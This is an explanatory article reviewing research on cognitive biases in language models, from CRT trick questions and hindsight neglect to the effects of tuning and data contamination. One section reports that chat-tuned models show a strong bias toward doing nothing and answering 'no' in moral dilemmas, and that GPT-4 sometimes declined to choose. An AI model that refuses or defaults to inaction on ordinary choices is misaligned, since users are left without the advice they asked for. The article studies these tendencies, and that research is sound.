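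The study didn't test framing or anchoring. All 200 questions have a correct answer, and none asks for a choice between gambles or for an estimate after an arbitrary number. The results therefore can't show whether the models' preferences had become more coherent, even though the preprints' abstracts describe the newer models as behaving in a "hyperrational manner". The published abstract omits that phrase.

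### Did writing out the steps make the difference?

ChatGPT and GPT-4 also answered in a new style. Text-davinci-003 would reply to the question about the bats with just "30 days", whereas 97% of ChatGPT's answers to the CRT tasks and 85% of GPT-4's included some chain-of-thought reasoning. ChatGPT solved the problem of the bats by calling the starting population P and writing an equation for the day n on which the cave is half full:

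½ × 2⁶⁰ × P = 2ⁿ × P, so n = 60 + log₂(½) = 59

To test whether this reasoning caused the improvement, Hagendorff and colleagues prompted the older model to reason and the newer ones not to. They added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to each task for text-davinci-003, which then always wrote out steps. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, and these models never wrote out steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each kind of task, again from the preprint's breakdown.

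| | Bat and ball | Widgets | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 31% | 48% |
| text-davinci-003 | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| text-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 42% | 26% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 100% | 24% | 56% |
| ChatGPT, no reasoning allowed | 80% | 28% | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-4, no reasoning allowed | 84% | 80% | 100% |

Reasoning helped text-davinci-003 avoid the traps, but the model often made a different mistake instead. Its intuitive answers fell from 80% to 29%, while its correct answers rose from 5% to 28% and its atypical ones from 15% to 43%. The instruction may also have helped by naming a method, since the gain was largest on the bat and ball tasks, the ones that call for algebra, and very small on the doubling tasks. When Hagendorff and Fabi used the more general "Let's think step by step" on an earlier set of tasks, only 18% of answers were correct and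 71% were still intuitive.

Without written reasoning, GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 88%, but its intuitive answers rose from none to 10%, so writing out the steps seems to have helped it avoid some of them. (The published paper gives GPT-4's normal score as both 95% and 96%, and the breakdown implies 143 tasks out of 150.)

ChatGPT's overall score barely changed without reasoning, because it did much worse on the bat and ball tasks but much better on the doubling tasks. It probably made slips in the long calculations it wrote for the doubling tasks, which can be solved by subtracting one day. Hagendorff and Fabi also attribute most of its errors on these tasks to faulty calculations.

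The widget tasks are the clearest exception to the claim that the errors disappeared. ChatGPT solved fewer of them than people did, and gave the intuitive but wrong answer 44% of the time. In most of those cases, it had written out its reasoning first.

The results on the illusions are further evidence that written reasoning wasn't essential. Hagendorff and colleagues note that ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered the illusions without chain-of-thought reasoning and were still mostly correct. They conclude that reasoning only partly explains the change and that the newer models also have "well-developed intuitions", meaning that their immediate answers had improved.

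The evidence for the first part of that conclusion is strong, but one supporting figure is wrong. The paper reports that GPT-4, when free to reason in writing, still solved 24% of the CRT tasks without doing so, but the breakdown gives 24 tasks, which is 16%.

The word "intuitions" is harder to justify. A language model passes each question through many layers before it produces a word, and may be able to do a short calculation along the way. A correct answer of "20 cents" with no explanation could come from such a calculation or from a pattern learned from similar puzzles, and the experiment can't show which.

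### What solved examples could teach an older model

If ChatGPT's immediate answers had improved through exposure to similar problems, an older model should improve in the same way. Hagendorff and colleagues tested this by showing text-davinci-003 up to 49 other tasks of the same kind, with their correct answers, before each CRT task.

| Task | Correct with no examples | Correct after examples | What the model could learn to do |
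|---|---|---|---|
| Widgets | 2% | 92% after 2 | Repeat the stated time |
| Doubling | 12% | 92% after 7 | Subtract one from the total time |
| Bat and ball | 0% | 78% after 30 | Halve the intuitive answer |

The rule for the bat and ball tasks follows from two equations. If the two items cost T together and one costs D more than the other, then the cheaper item costs

(T − D) / 2

text-davinci-003 always gave the intuitive answer, T − D, when it had no examples. It only had to learn to halve this, but that took far more examples than learning to repeat a number.

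These results show that a modest number of similar problems can almost eliminate the intuitive answers. The model may not have understood the problems any better, since a simple rule is enough to solve each kind. Training ChatGPT on such problems could have produced much of the improvement, but the results don't show that OpenAI did so.

No such rule works for the illusions, because each one contains a different factual mistake. Even so, ten or more examples raised text-davinci-003's score from 18% to over 64%. Just telling it to think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions raised the score to 54%. Both methods suggest that something is wrong with the question. The model already had the relevant knowledge in most cases, so it may mainly have needed this cue to use it.

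### Possible causes of the change

Hagendorff and colleagues could only speculate about what OpenAI had changed, because the company had published little about its training. They considered three possible causes besides written reasoning.

OpenAI made ChatGPT by tuning text-davinci-003 for conversation, so the two models are probably about the same size. Size therefore can't explain why ChatGPT did so much better, though it may have contributed to GPT-4's further gains. Size doesn't closely predict the rate of intuitive answers in other developers' models either. Hagendorff and Fabi found that a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) gave intuitive answers 63% of the time, compared with 56% for BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

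Size can still matter within one family of models. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tracked two OLMo3 models during pre-training, when they learn only to predict text, using 200 variants of each CRT problem. The 7-billion-parameter model mostly kept giving the intuitive answer to the bat and ball and lily pad problems. Late in training, the 32-billion-parameter model alternated between the intuitive answer and the correct one. A large enough base model can evidently find the correct answer without tuning, but not reliably.

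OpenAI had already used human feedback to train text-davinci-003, which still gave the tempting wrong answer to most of the trick questions, so human feedback alone is not enough to explain the change. For ChatGPT, trainers also wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and Hagendorff and colleagues thought this might have helped.

They thought ChatGPT's training had probably included enough CRT-like problems for it to answer them immediately. This explanation is less convincing for the illusions, which vary much more.

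More recent models still avoid the intuitive answers, except perhaps when they are imitating people. In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), models played individual people and took two versions of the CRT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered everything correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave one intuitive answer in 2,400. But Claude Sonnet 5 gave the intuitive answer 33% of the time on one of the tests, about as often as people do. Turning off its extended reasoning removed most of these errors, which suggests that the model was reasoning about how a person might get the question wrong rather than answering hastily.

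### How the versions of the study differ

The June 2023 preprint by Hagendorff and Fabi shows the same pattern as the published paper, but with higher scores for the newer models.

| | June 2023 preprint | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, intuitive on the CRT | 87% | 80% |
| ChatGPT, correct on the CRT | 78% | 59% |
| GPT-4, correct on the CRT | 99% | 96% |
| text-davinci-003, correct on illusions | 26% | 18% |
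| ChatGPT, correct on illusions | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4, correct on illusions | 92% | 88% |

The published figures are the ones to use because they come from a newer set of questions, which the people in the study also answered.

Nearly all of the drop in ChatGPT's CRT score comes from the widget tasks, where it got 78% right in the preprint and 24% in the later version. The older tasks follow the order of the original widget problem. One gives the time two cleaners need for two rooms, then asks about five cleaners and five rooms. The jackets example from the newer set asks the question first and gives the facts afterwards. ChatGPT may have relied on the familiar order, although OpenAI could also have changed the model between the two tests.

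### Hindsight neglect

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a similar result from a separate task called hindsight neglect. In this task, a model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, ignoring how the bet turned out.

An anonymous entrant called The Floating Droid submitted the hindsight neglect task to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The contest drew 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*).

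Each prompt begins with ten solved examples. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He plays and loses, and the answer given is that he made the wrong decision. In all ten examples, the good bets win and the bad bets lose. The final question breaks this pattern. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he plays and wins. The expected value of his bet is

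0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70

David was therefore lucky, and the correct answer is that he made the wrong decision. Hardly anyone would want this bet, whatever their attitude to risk. The model judges David's decision rather than choosing a gamble itself, so the task doesn't measure the model's own preferences.

Small models did no better than guessing. As models grew, most did worse than guessing, because they had learned from the examples to call any winning bet a good decision. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 "reverses this trend", with accuracy close to 100%.

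At least one model did so before GPT-4. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested four sizes of Google's PaLM model on the same prompts.

| PaLM parameters | Accuracy on hindsight neglect |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 46.7% |
| 8 billion | 20.0% |
| 62 billion | 44.8% |
| 540 billion | 88.3% |

This is the same three-stage curve that Hagendorff and colleagues found, in which answers are near-random at first, then systematically wrong, then mostly correct. But the PaLM models had no instruction tuning, so greater size and more training on text were enough to reverse the trend. For ChatGPT, size was the one explanation that didn't seem to fit, so similar curves can evidently have different causes.

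Wei and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit both cases. They suggest that each of these tasks contains an easier "distractor task". A small model can do neither task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do only the easy one, so it is consistently wrong. A large model can do the real task. In hindsight neglect, the easy task is to check whether the person won. In the bat and ball problem, it would be to subtract one price from the other. Wei and colleagues call this speculative and did not test it. McKenzie and colleagues instead attribute hindsight neglect to misleading examples.

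Some commenters on *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the LessWrong post that announced the first winners, doubted that the larger models were making a mistake. They pointed out that the ten examples fit two rules equally well, judging by the odds and judging by the result. One commenter expected ordinary people to go by the result. The organisers replied that human annotators had agreed with the intended answers every time. The intended reading is therefore reasonable, but the task still partly measures how a model interprets ambiguous examples, so a model could fail it and still be able to calculate expected values.

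It is also unclear why GPT-4 succeeded. McKenzie and colleagues could not establish whether OpenAI had tested a version tuned with human feedback. A commenter on the LessWrong post *inverse scaling prize second round winners* wondered whether OpenAI had deliberately trained the model not to make such mistakes. OpenAI's report doesn't give enough detail to settle either question.

GPT-4's success on another of the contest's tasks is less informative than it looks. The task tests a rule of logic that people also find difficult. For example, if John having a pet means he has a dog, and he has no dog, then he has no pet. Larger models tended to reject this valid argument, while GPT-4 was almost always right. But the correct answer to every question in the set is "Yes", so a model that always answered "Yes" would get a perfect score.

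The old errors have not returned in models that reason at length before answering. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the contest's tasks, including hindsight neglect, with different lengths of reasoning. On most of these tasks, accuracy stayed level or rose as the models reasoned longer, but it fell on some new tasks designed to mislead them.

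## The case that training changed the biases instead of removing them

Hagendorff and colleagues asked only questions that had a correct answer. In the same year, Itzhak and colleagues tested an overlapping set of models on two kinds of choice and one kind of logical judgment, comparing base models with tuned versions of the same models. In most comparisons, the base model showed little or no human-like bias and the tuned one showed a good deal. If they are right, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant improved answers to trick questions but can also produce biases.

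### Three tasks and one score

The decoy effect is a change in people's choice between two options when someone adds a third that is clearly worse than one of them. Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. A third phone at $440 with a rating of 50 would be a decoy. It costs more than the $350 phone and has a lower rating, so nobody should want it, but its rating is still higher than the $130 phone's. Adding it tends to draw people toward the $350 phone, which is called the target. Someone who picks the $130 phone from the first two but the $350 phone from all three can't be choosing from one stable ranking.

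The certainty task copies Kahneman and Tversky's pairs of gambles. One pair, for example, offers a choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, then repeats the choice with both probabilities divided by four. The target is the $3,000 option.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. An example is "All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent things. Therefore some diamonds are transparent things." The conclusion is true but the argument is invalid, because the transparent gems might all be gems other than diamonds. The control version uses invented words ("All zint are thade"), so knowledge of the world can't influence the answer.

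The bias score is a subtraction:

bias score = share choosing the target in the treatment condition − share choosing it in the control condition

The treatment condition contains the feature that should trigger the bias, such as the decoy or the sure sum. If a model chooses the target in 90% of treatment prompts and 70% of control prompts, its score is the difference, 0.20. A score of 1 is the largest possible bias in the human direction, and a negative score means a shift the other way. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents would score 0.45 on the certainty pair above, because 80% took the sure sum and 35% took the smaller prize when neither was certain. They would score 0.65 on the pair with a sure 2,400.

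For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, and the treatment arguments are those where belief and logic agree. One score covers valid arguments with believable conclusions, and the other covers invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, such as "some gems are rubies, so some diamonds are rubies." A high score means that the model judges an argument correctly much more often when its knowledge of the world supports the correct answer.

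Itzhak and colleagues made their prompts by filling a few templates with many values. They made 336 control and 504 treatment prompts for the certainty effect, and 672 of each for belief bias. The decoy prompts covered frying pans, phones, cars and property. For the certainty and decoy prompts, they used every possible order of the options.

### What tuning did to the scores

The table lists each base model above its tuned versions. T5 is from Google, and Mistral is from the French company of the same name.

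| Model | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments | Decoy, dearer target | Decoy, cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
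| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

The certainty scores of OpenAI's models rise from nothing to about the human level. Text-davinci-002 had instruction tuning, and text-davinci-003 added human feedback, which suggests that each step increased the bias. But OpenAI did not publish exactly how these models differ. The other two families give a cleaner test because instruction tuning is the only known difference between the two models in each. Belief bias was clearly higher in both tuned models. The certainty effect was also clearly higher in Mistral-Instruct, but the increase from T5 to Flan-T5 was not statistically significant.

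The decoy results are mixed. Mistral-Instruct showed the effect when the target was the more expensive product but not when it was the cheaper one, and Flan-T5 did the reverse. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 partly because it chose the more expensive product almost every time when there were only two, so a decoy could hardly make that choice more common. When the decoy, a worse and even more expensive product, was added, the model sometimes chose it instead, which people who show the effect do not usually do.

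GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose, so Itzhak and colleagues first showed it one unrelated example, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. They did the same with text-davinci-003 for comparison.

| With one unrelated example | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Decoy, dearer target | 0.00 | 0.38 |
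| Decoy, cheaper target | 0.03 | 0.05 |

GPT-4's certainty effect was half as large as the older model's and its belief bias was slightly smaller, but it had a strong decoy effect that the older model lacked. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a general loss of bias in GPT-4. The effect sizes call for caution, though, because a good part of the certainty score comes from the format of the prompt. A single irrelevant example cut text-davinci-003's score from 0.67 to 0.43.

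### What a score of zero means

The case that tuning created these biases depends on the base models' near-zero scores, which are the least reliable results in the study. Itzhak and colleagues read the tuned models' answers, such as "Option 1", directly from the text, but for base models they compared the probabilities of the possible answers. They also adjusted for how likely each answer was after the word "Answer:" alone, in case a model favoured "Option 2" whatever the question. In small trials, the same adjustment made little difference to the tuned models' results, so the method of reading answers probably doesn't explain their high scores.

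A base model can still score zero without weighing the options. In the decoy task, davinci picked the last option almost every time. With every order included, a model that always did this would choose the target in half of the two-option prompts and a third of the three-option ones:

1/3 − 1/2 ≈ −0.17

Davinci's negative decoy scores, −0.15 and −0.17, are what this habit predicts. On the certainty task, where both conditions have two options, the same habit would give a score of 0.00. A model that called every argument valid would also score 0.00 for belief bias. A score of zero from a base model is therefore poor evidence of coherent preferences or sound logic.

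Tuning may then have enabled the models to follow the task well enough to show a bias. Hagendorff and colleagues' small models likewise gave few intuitive answers because they could barely do the problems. The accuracy figures fit this reading, since among the three OpenAI models in the main comparison, those that judged arguments more accurately also had higher belief scores. GPT-4 was an exception, with 84% accuracy and a smaller bias than the two tuned models.

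Mistral provides the most direct evidence that a bias can be present before tuning. When its prompt included a few unrelated examples of the answer format, the base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's score without examples. But the other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so trouble with the answer format can't fully explain the low scores.

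### Five effects in ChatGPT

Itzhak and colleagues didn't include ChatGPT, the first model in which the trick-question errors became uncommon. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT for five effects and found all of them. They wrote new prompts, partly because ChatGPT avoided questions about money, and gave the same prompts to people. They started a new conversation for each ChatGPT run.

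| Effect | Task | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Think of a random number from 10 to 20, or from 100 to 200, then estimate how many books a bartender owns | Means of 20.8 and 106.0 | Means of 22.5 and 80.5 |
| Representativeness (judging by resemblance to a type) | Is a woman reading in a café more likely to be an artist, or an artist who likes to read? | 18 of 20 chose the second | 10 of 20 chose the second |
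| Availability (judging by what comes to mind easily) | Choose between phones A and B. B is cheaper and better rated, but the boss's brother had one that broke | 20 of 20 chose A | 14 of 20 chose A |
| Framing | Rate a medicine after which 70 of 100 patients improved, or 30 of 100 did not | 5 and 4 out of 7 | 5.2 and 4.6 out of 7 |
| Endowment (valuing a thing more because one owns it) | Give away one of two identical coins, one owned for two years and one found today | 37 of 40 kept the older one | 34 of 40 kept the older one |

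The anchoring result comes from 30 runs with each range. Suri and colleagues report means and significance tests, which can be used to calculate Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the typical spread of the answers. It is about 2.3 for ChatGPT and 1.4 for people, both very large effects. Ten further runs with GPT-4 gave similar means, 22 and 94. For framing, the effect among people was about 0.85. ChatGPT has no comparable figure because it gave the same rating in all 11 runs of each version.

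That lack of variation is also a weakness. Eleven identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of how ChatGPT would answer a slightly different prompt, and Suri and colleagues warn that it was very sensitive to wording. The framing task also asked for a rating rather than a choice, so it is a looser test than the disease problem.

A more serious problem is that ChatGPT had to say how "a hypothetical doctor" would rate the medicine and, in the coin task, to take the perspective of a coin collector. A model with no framing bias of its own might correctly predict that a doctor would give the second description a lower rating. The coin task has another problem, because people can reasonably be fond of a coin they have kept for two years, and sentimental value was the reason ChatGPT gave most often.

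The anchoring and phone results are harder to dismiss on these grounds. They make it likely that ChatGPT could avoid the bat-and-ball trap while an irrelevant number or anecdote still influenced its answers.

Suri and colleagues had meant to use the Linda problem, which ChatGPT consistently got wrong in their early tests. Suri then described the error in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT answered correctly. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had used human feedback to correct it. On their new problem with the same structure, ChatGPT still made the error in 18 of 20 runs, so whatever corrected its answer to the Linda problem had not removed the conjunction fallacy.

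### Text-davinci-003 and the limits of instruction tuning

Text-davinci-003 is evidence against the idea that instruction tuning made the intuitive answers disappear. It had already been instruction-tuned when it gave the intuitive but wrong answer to most of the trick questions, and its certainty score was the highest that Itzhak and colleagues recorded. Whatever removed the intuitive answers from ChatGPT must have come later or been of a different kind.

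The same model is also evidence against the opposite claim, that tuning simply makes models more biased. ChatGPT was made by further tuning a model in the text-davinci-003 line, and that tuning coincided with a large drop in intuitive answers. "Tuning" covers many kinds of training, and its effect presumably depends on which answers it rewards. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of bias and reasoning length, treats the two findings as complementary, with tuning weakening some biases and introducing others.

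Human feedback is one way biases can enter a model. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people will prefer, and then trains the language model to score well on it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that if the people who rate responses fall for the Linda problem, the reward model will learn their mistake and the language model may reproduce or even amplify it. Human feedback can't explain the biases in Flan-T5 or Mistral-Instruct, which acquired them through instruction tuning alone. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that the instruction data may contain similar questions with human-like answers, but they did not check.

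### Separating pretraining from tuning

Comparing one base model with its tuned version can't show whether the tuning data created a bias or brought out one that was already there. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to settle this by swapping the tuning data. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases. Models tuned on the same instructions should show similar biases if the instructions determine them, while models with the same base should if pretraining does.

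The base model mattered more than the tuning instructions. A silhouette score measures how much closer items are to their own group than to the other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping the tuned models by base model gave 0.104, grouping them by instructions gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Even the grouping by base model was loose, but it was statistically significant, while the grouping by instructions was not. With separate scores for each of the 200 scenarios per bias, both groupings were significant, and the grouping by base model still scored higher (0.066 against 0.034).

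The average scores for four of the biases show the pattern.

| | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Certainty | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Belief, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The framing score changed by more than 0.3 with a different base model but barely changed with different instruction-tuning data. Other biases followed this pattern less clearly, partly because of chance. OLMo's certainty score after tuning on Tulu-2 was −0.15, −0.02 or 0.16, depending only on the random seed. This noise makes small differences in the 2023 results hard to interpret, though it could not produce a score of 0.67.

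The 2025 experiment also found that tuning made one model less human-like on two measures without making it more consistent. The version of OLMo tuned by its own developers had a certainty score of −0.13, compared with 0.00 for the base model, and a score for valid arguments of −0.32, compared with 0.04. These lower scores look like a reduction in bias, but both are further from zero than the base model's. On invalid arguments, the tuned model's belief bias was 0.53, up from 0.00.

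Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that tuning makes only minor adjustments. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that, among tuned models, the choice of base matters more than the choice between two sets of instructions. It does not show how much tuning of any kind changes a base model. The method may also have understated the effect of tuning, since the researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their retuned T5 had a framing score of 0.11, compared with 0.44 for the fully tuned Flan-T5. However, the biases of six fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped by base model, which makes it less likely that LoRA produced the result.

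*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines OLMo models at each stage of training. It measures how far a cue in the prompt changes the probability of an answer, using questions the model gets right without the cue. The final stage, reinforcement learning, raised this susceptibility by 0.074 in a 7-billion-parameter model, 0.015 in a 13-billion one and 0.031 in a 32-billion one. The paper attributes the effect to a mechanism that forms in pretraining and that later training adjusts. If so, both of Itzhak's papers are partly right, because the tendency comes from pretraining and tuning can strengthen it.

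### Biases that people don't share

Tuning can also produce inconsistencies that are rare in people. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. They then ran two further comparisons with 474 and 491 people.

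The models had a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing over acting, than people did. Some dilemmas set self-interest against helping others, such as whether to leave a hated job that does a lot of good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

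The second bias was toward the word "no". Suppose your roommate needs help while you are on an important call. A model that answers "no" both to "Do you leave the call to help?" and to "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" has given contradictory advice. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, rewording the question this way changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The averages for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

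Omission bias is not clearly an error, since many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. That defence does not apply to the yes-no bias, which violates invariance in the same way as a framing effect. The yes-no bias also appears in models newer than the GPT-4 that Hagendorff and colleagues tested.

Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chat version had both biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Because Centaur had been tuned to answer experimental questions, its lack of bias is harder to explain as a failure to follow the task than the base model's. The biases seem to come from tuning a model to be a chatbot rather than from tuning in general, although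 the comparison covers only one family of models.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Instruct acquired a preference for harmless options during preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. A sister model, OLMo 3 Think, went through the same stages without acquiring it. The Think model's pairs compared the quality of reasoning, whereas the Instruct model's pairs compared chat responses. This preference isn't one of the classic biases, but the result supports the idea that the content of the training data matters more than the method.

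The yes-no bias may be weaker evidence about the models' moral judgment than it appears from Cheung and colleagues' figures. In a yes-or-no question, a preference for the word "no" looks the same as a preference for whichever option comes last or for a particular verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these by varying the wording, order and labels across 1.35 million trials with ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The largest apparent yes-no biases came almost entirely from the words and their position. Several of the newest models showed almost no bias on the usual test, which reverses the question, but still favored one verdict in a way this test couldn't detect. When models gave their decisions in free text, the results agreed well with a separate graded measure of their views (median correlation 0.87). Much of the inconsistency therefore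 comes from how the models answer, though a user who asks a yes-or-no question still gets inconsistent advice.

### Evidence that tuning makes models less human-like

The most extensive evidence against the idea that tuning gives models human biases comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues' *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). They assembled nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments, then measured how much probability each model gave to each response. Across the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, tuned models almost always predicted people's responses worse than their base models did. The average effect was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.11 for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training.

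The gap has grown in newer models. Among instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. It was among the largest in experiments on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models may pick up human mental shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. That would fit the disappearance of the intuitive answers.

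This conflicts with the 2023 results less than it appears to. A model fits human data badly if it either avoids people's mistakes or makes mistakes that people don't, such as saying "no" to both versions of a question. Predicting people's responses across hundreds of experiments is also a different test from showing a certainty effect on one set of gambles. Training can also improve the fit. Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, even on tasks outside its training data, with an average effect of 0.28.

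## Whether the models reasoned or recognised the questions

A correct answer to the bat and ball problem looks the same whether a model worked it out or learned it from one of the many web pages that explain it. Contamination means that a test item, or a close copy, was in a model's training data. It is the main alternative to the explanation that ChatGPT and GPT-4 reasoned better than GPT-3. To tell the two apart, a researcher can change a familiar question so that its correct answer changes, and see whether the model's answer changes too.

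A model can benefit from contamination without memorising a question word for word. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Most lost accuracy as the wording moved further from the original, by an average of 20 percentage points in law and ethics. DeepSeek-R1 partly recalled 77% of the items tested but recalled none exactly.

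### Altered versions of famous problems

Binz and Schulz altered four of their famous problems in ways meant to confuse GPT-3.

- **Cabs:** The problem still said that 85% of the city's cabs are green and 15% blue, but it now asked for the probability that the cab in the accident was black. The answer should be zero. GPT-3 answered 0.2.
- **Cards:** GPT-3 had correctly turned over A and 7 when the cards were listed as A, K, 4 and 7. When the order was 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K.
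- **Bat and ball:** The bat now cost "$1.00 more than the bat", which is impossible. GPT-3 still answered 10 cents.
- **Cause and effect:** GPT-3 had correctly answered four questions about which of several pills could have killed a man. Binz and Schulz retold the problem with coloured objects, some of which make a box sound. GPT-3 then denied that the box would have sounded without the harmless yellow object, and in its next answer said that the green object alone would make it sound.

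The card problem is the most informative of the four. Its logic doesn't depend on the order of the cards, and turning over K can never test a rule about vowels, a mistake few people make. Both times, GPT-3 chose A and whichever card came last, so position may have mattered more than logic. The original prompt also described cards with a number on one side and a coloured patch on the other, as in a different version of the task, but then showed letters. GPT-3 still gave the textbook answer, as a model relying on memory would.

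The other results are weaker. The cab problem gives 0.2 as the witness's error rate, so GPT-3 may have just picked that number from the text. But the question also implies that a black cab was possible. Someone who took the second "bat" for a typing error would be right to answer the usual problem, and GPT-3 answered 10 cents to that problem too. Binz and Schulz also report only one answer to each question. Their examples show that some of GPT-3's correct answers were fragile, but not how many.

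### New wording in an old template

Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new questions to avoid contamination, but these keep the structure and much of the phrasing of the old ones. The list in Hagendorff and Fabi's preprint includes questions about a pot that costs $24 more than a pan and three bees that pollinate three flowers in three minutes. A model that has learned how the bat and ball problem works only has to put in the new numbers.

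At least two of the doubling tasks on that list can't be solved by the shortcut of subtracting one from the total time. In one, the depth of snow doubles every two hours and reaches a metre after 20 hours, so it was half a metre deep after 18 hours, not 19. In the other, the temperature of a fire doubles every five minutes. GPT-4 solved 49 of the 50 doubling tasks, so if the answer key is correct, it got at least one of these two right and wasn't always just subtracting one. It may still have been following a learned rule about going back one doubling.

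Hagendorff and Fabi also ran a control on text-davinci-003 that removed the trap from each of the 150 CRT tasks.

- **Bat and ball:** "The food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker" became "The food processor costs $40." The two items cost $200 together, so the rice cooker now costs $160 instead of $80.
- **Widgets:** The original says that two cleaners clean two rooms in two hours, and asks how long five cleaners need for five rooms. The new version asks how long two cleaners need for five rooms, which is five hours.
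- **Doubling:** Without the sentence about doubling, a patch of moss that covers a rock in 264 days can be assumed to cover half of it in 132.

The model solved nearly all of the simplified tasks. Hagendorff and Fabi conclude that phrases such as "more than" trigger the error, as they do in people, by leading the reader to solve an easier problem.

The results also support a less favourable interpretation. In each example, the correct answer to the simplified question is also the intuitive wrong answer to the original. The table shows how often text-davinci-003 gave that kind of answer in each case.

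| Task | Original question, where it is wrong | Simplified question, where it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 100% | 100% |
| Widgets | 66% | 86% |
| Doubling | 94% | 98% |

On the bat and ball tasks, removing the phrase did not change the kind of answer text-davinci-003 gave. A model that ignored the words "more than the rice cooker" would produce exactly these results, so the high scores on the simplified questions are poor evidence that text-davinci-003 used their full wording. It seems to have treated both versions as the same simple subtraction.

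Hagendorff and Fabi report this control only for text-davinci-003, but it would have been more informative for ChatGPT and GPT-4. If those models had learned to halve the obvious answer whenever a question resembled the bat and ball problem, they would have said $80 for the rice cooker even after the trap was gone.

### Different problems and different mistakes

Yax and colleagues also wrote new questions, covering the conjunction fallacy as well as the CRT. In *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, a post about their study, they describe giving people and about a dozen models, mostly from OpenAI, the same new versions of the CRT, the Linda problem and its companion about a man called Bill. They found the same three stages as Hagendorff and colleagues, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 doing better than people.

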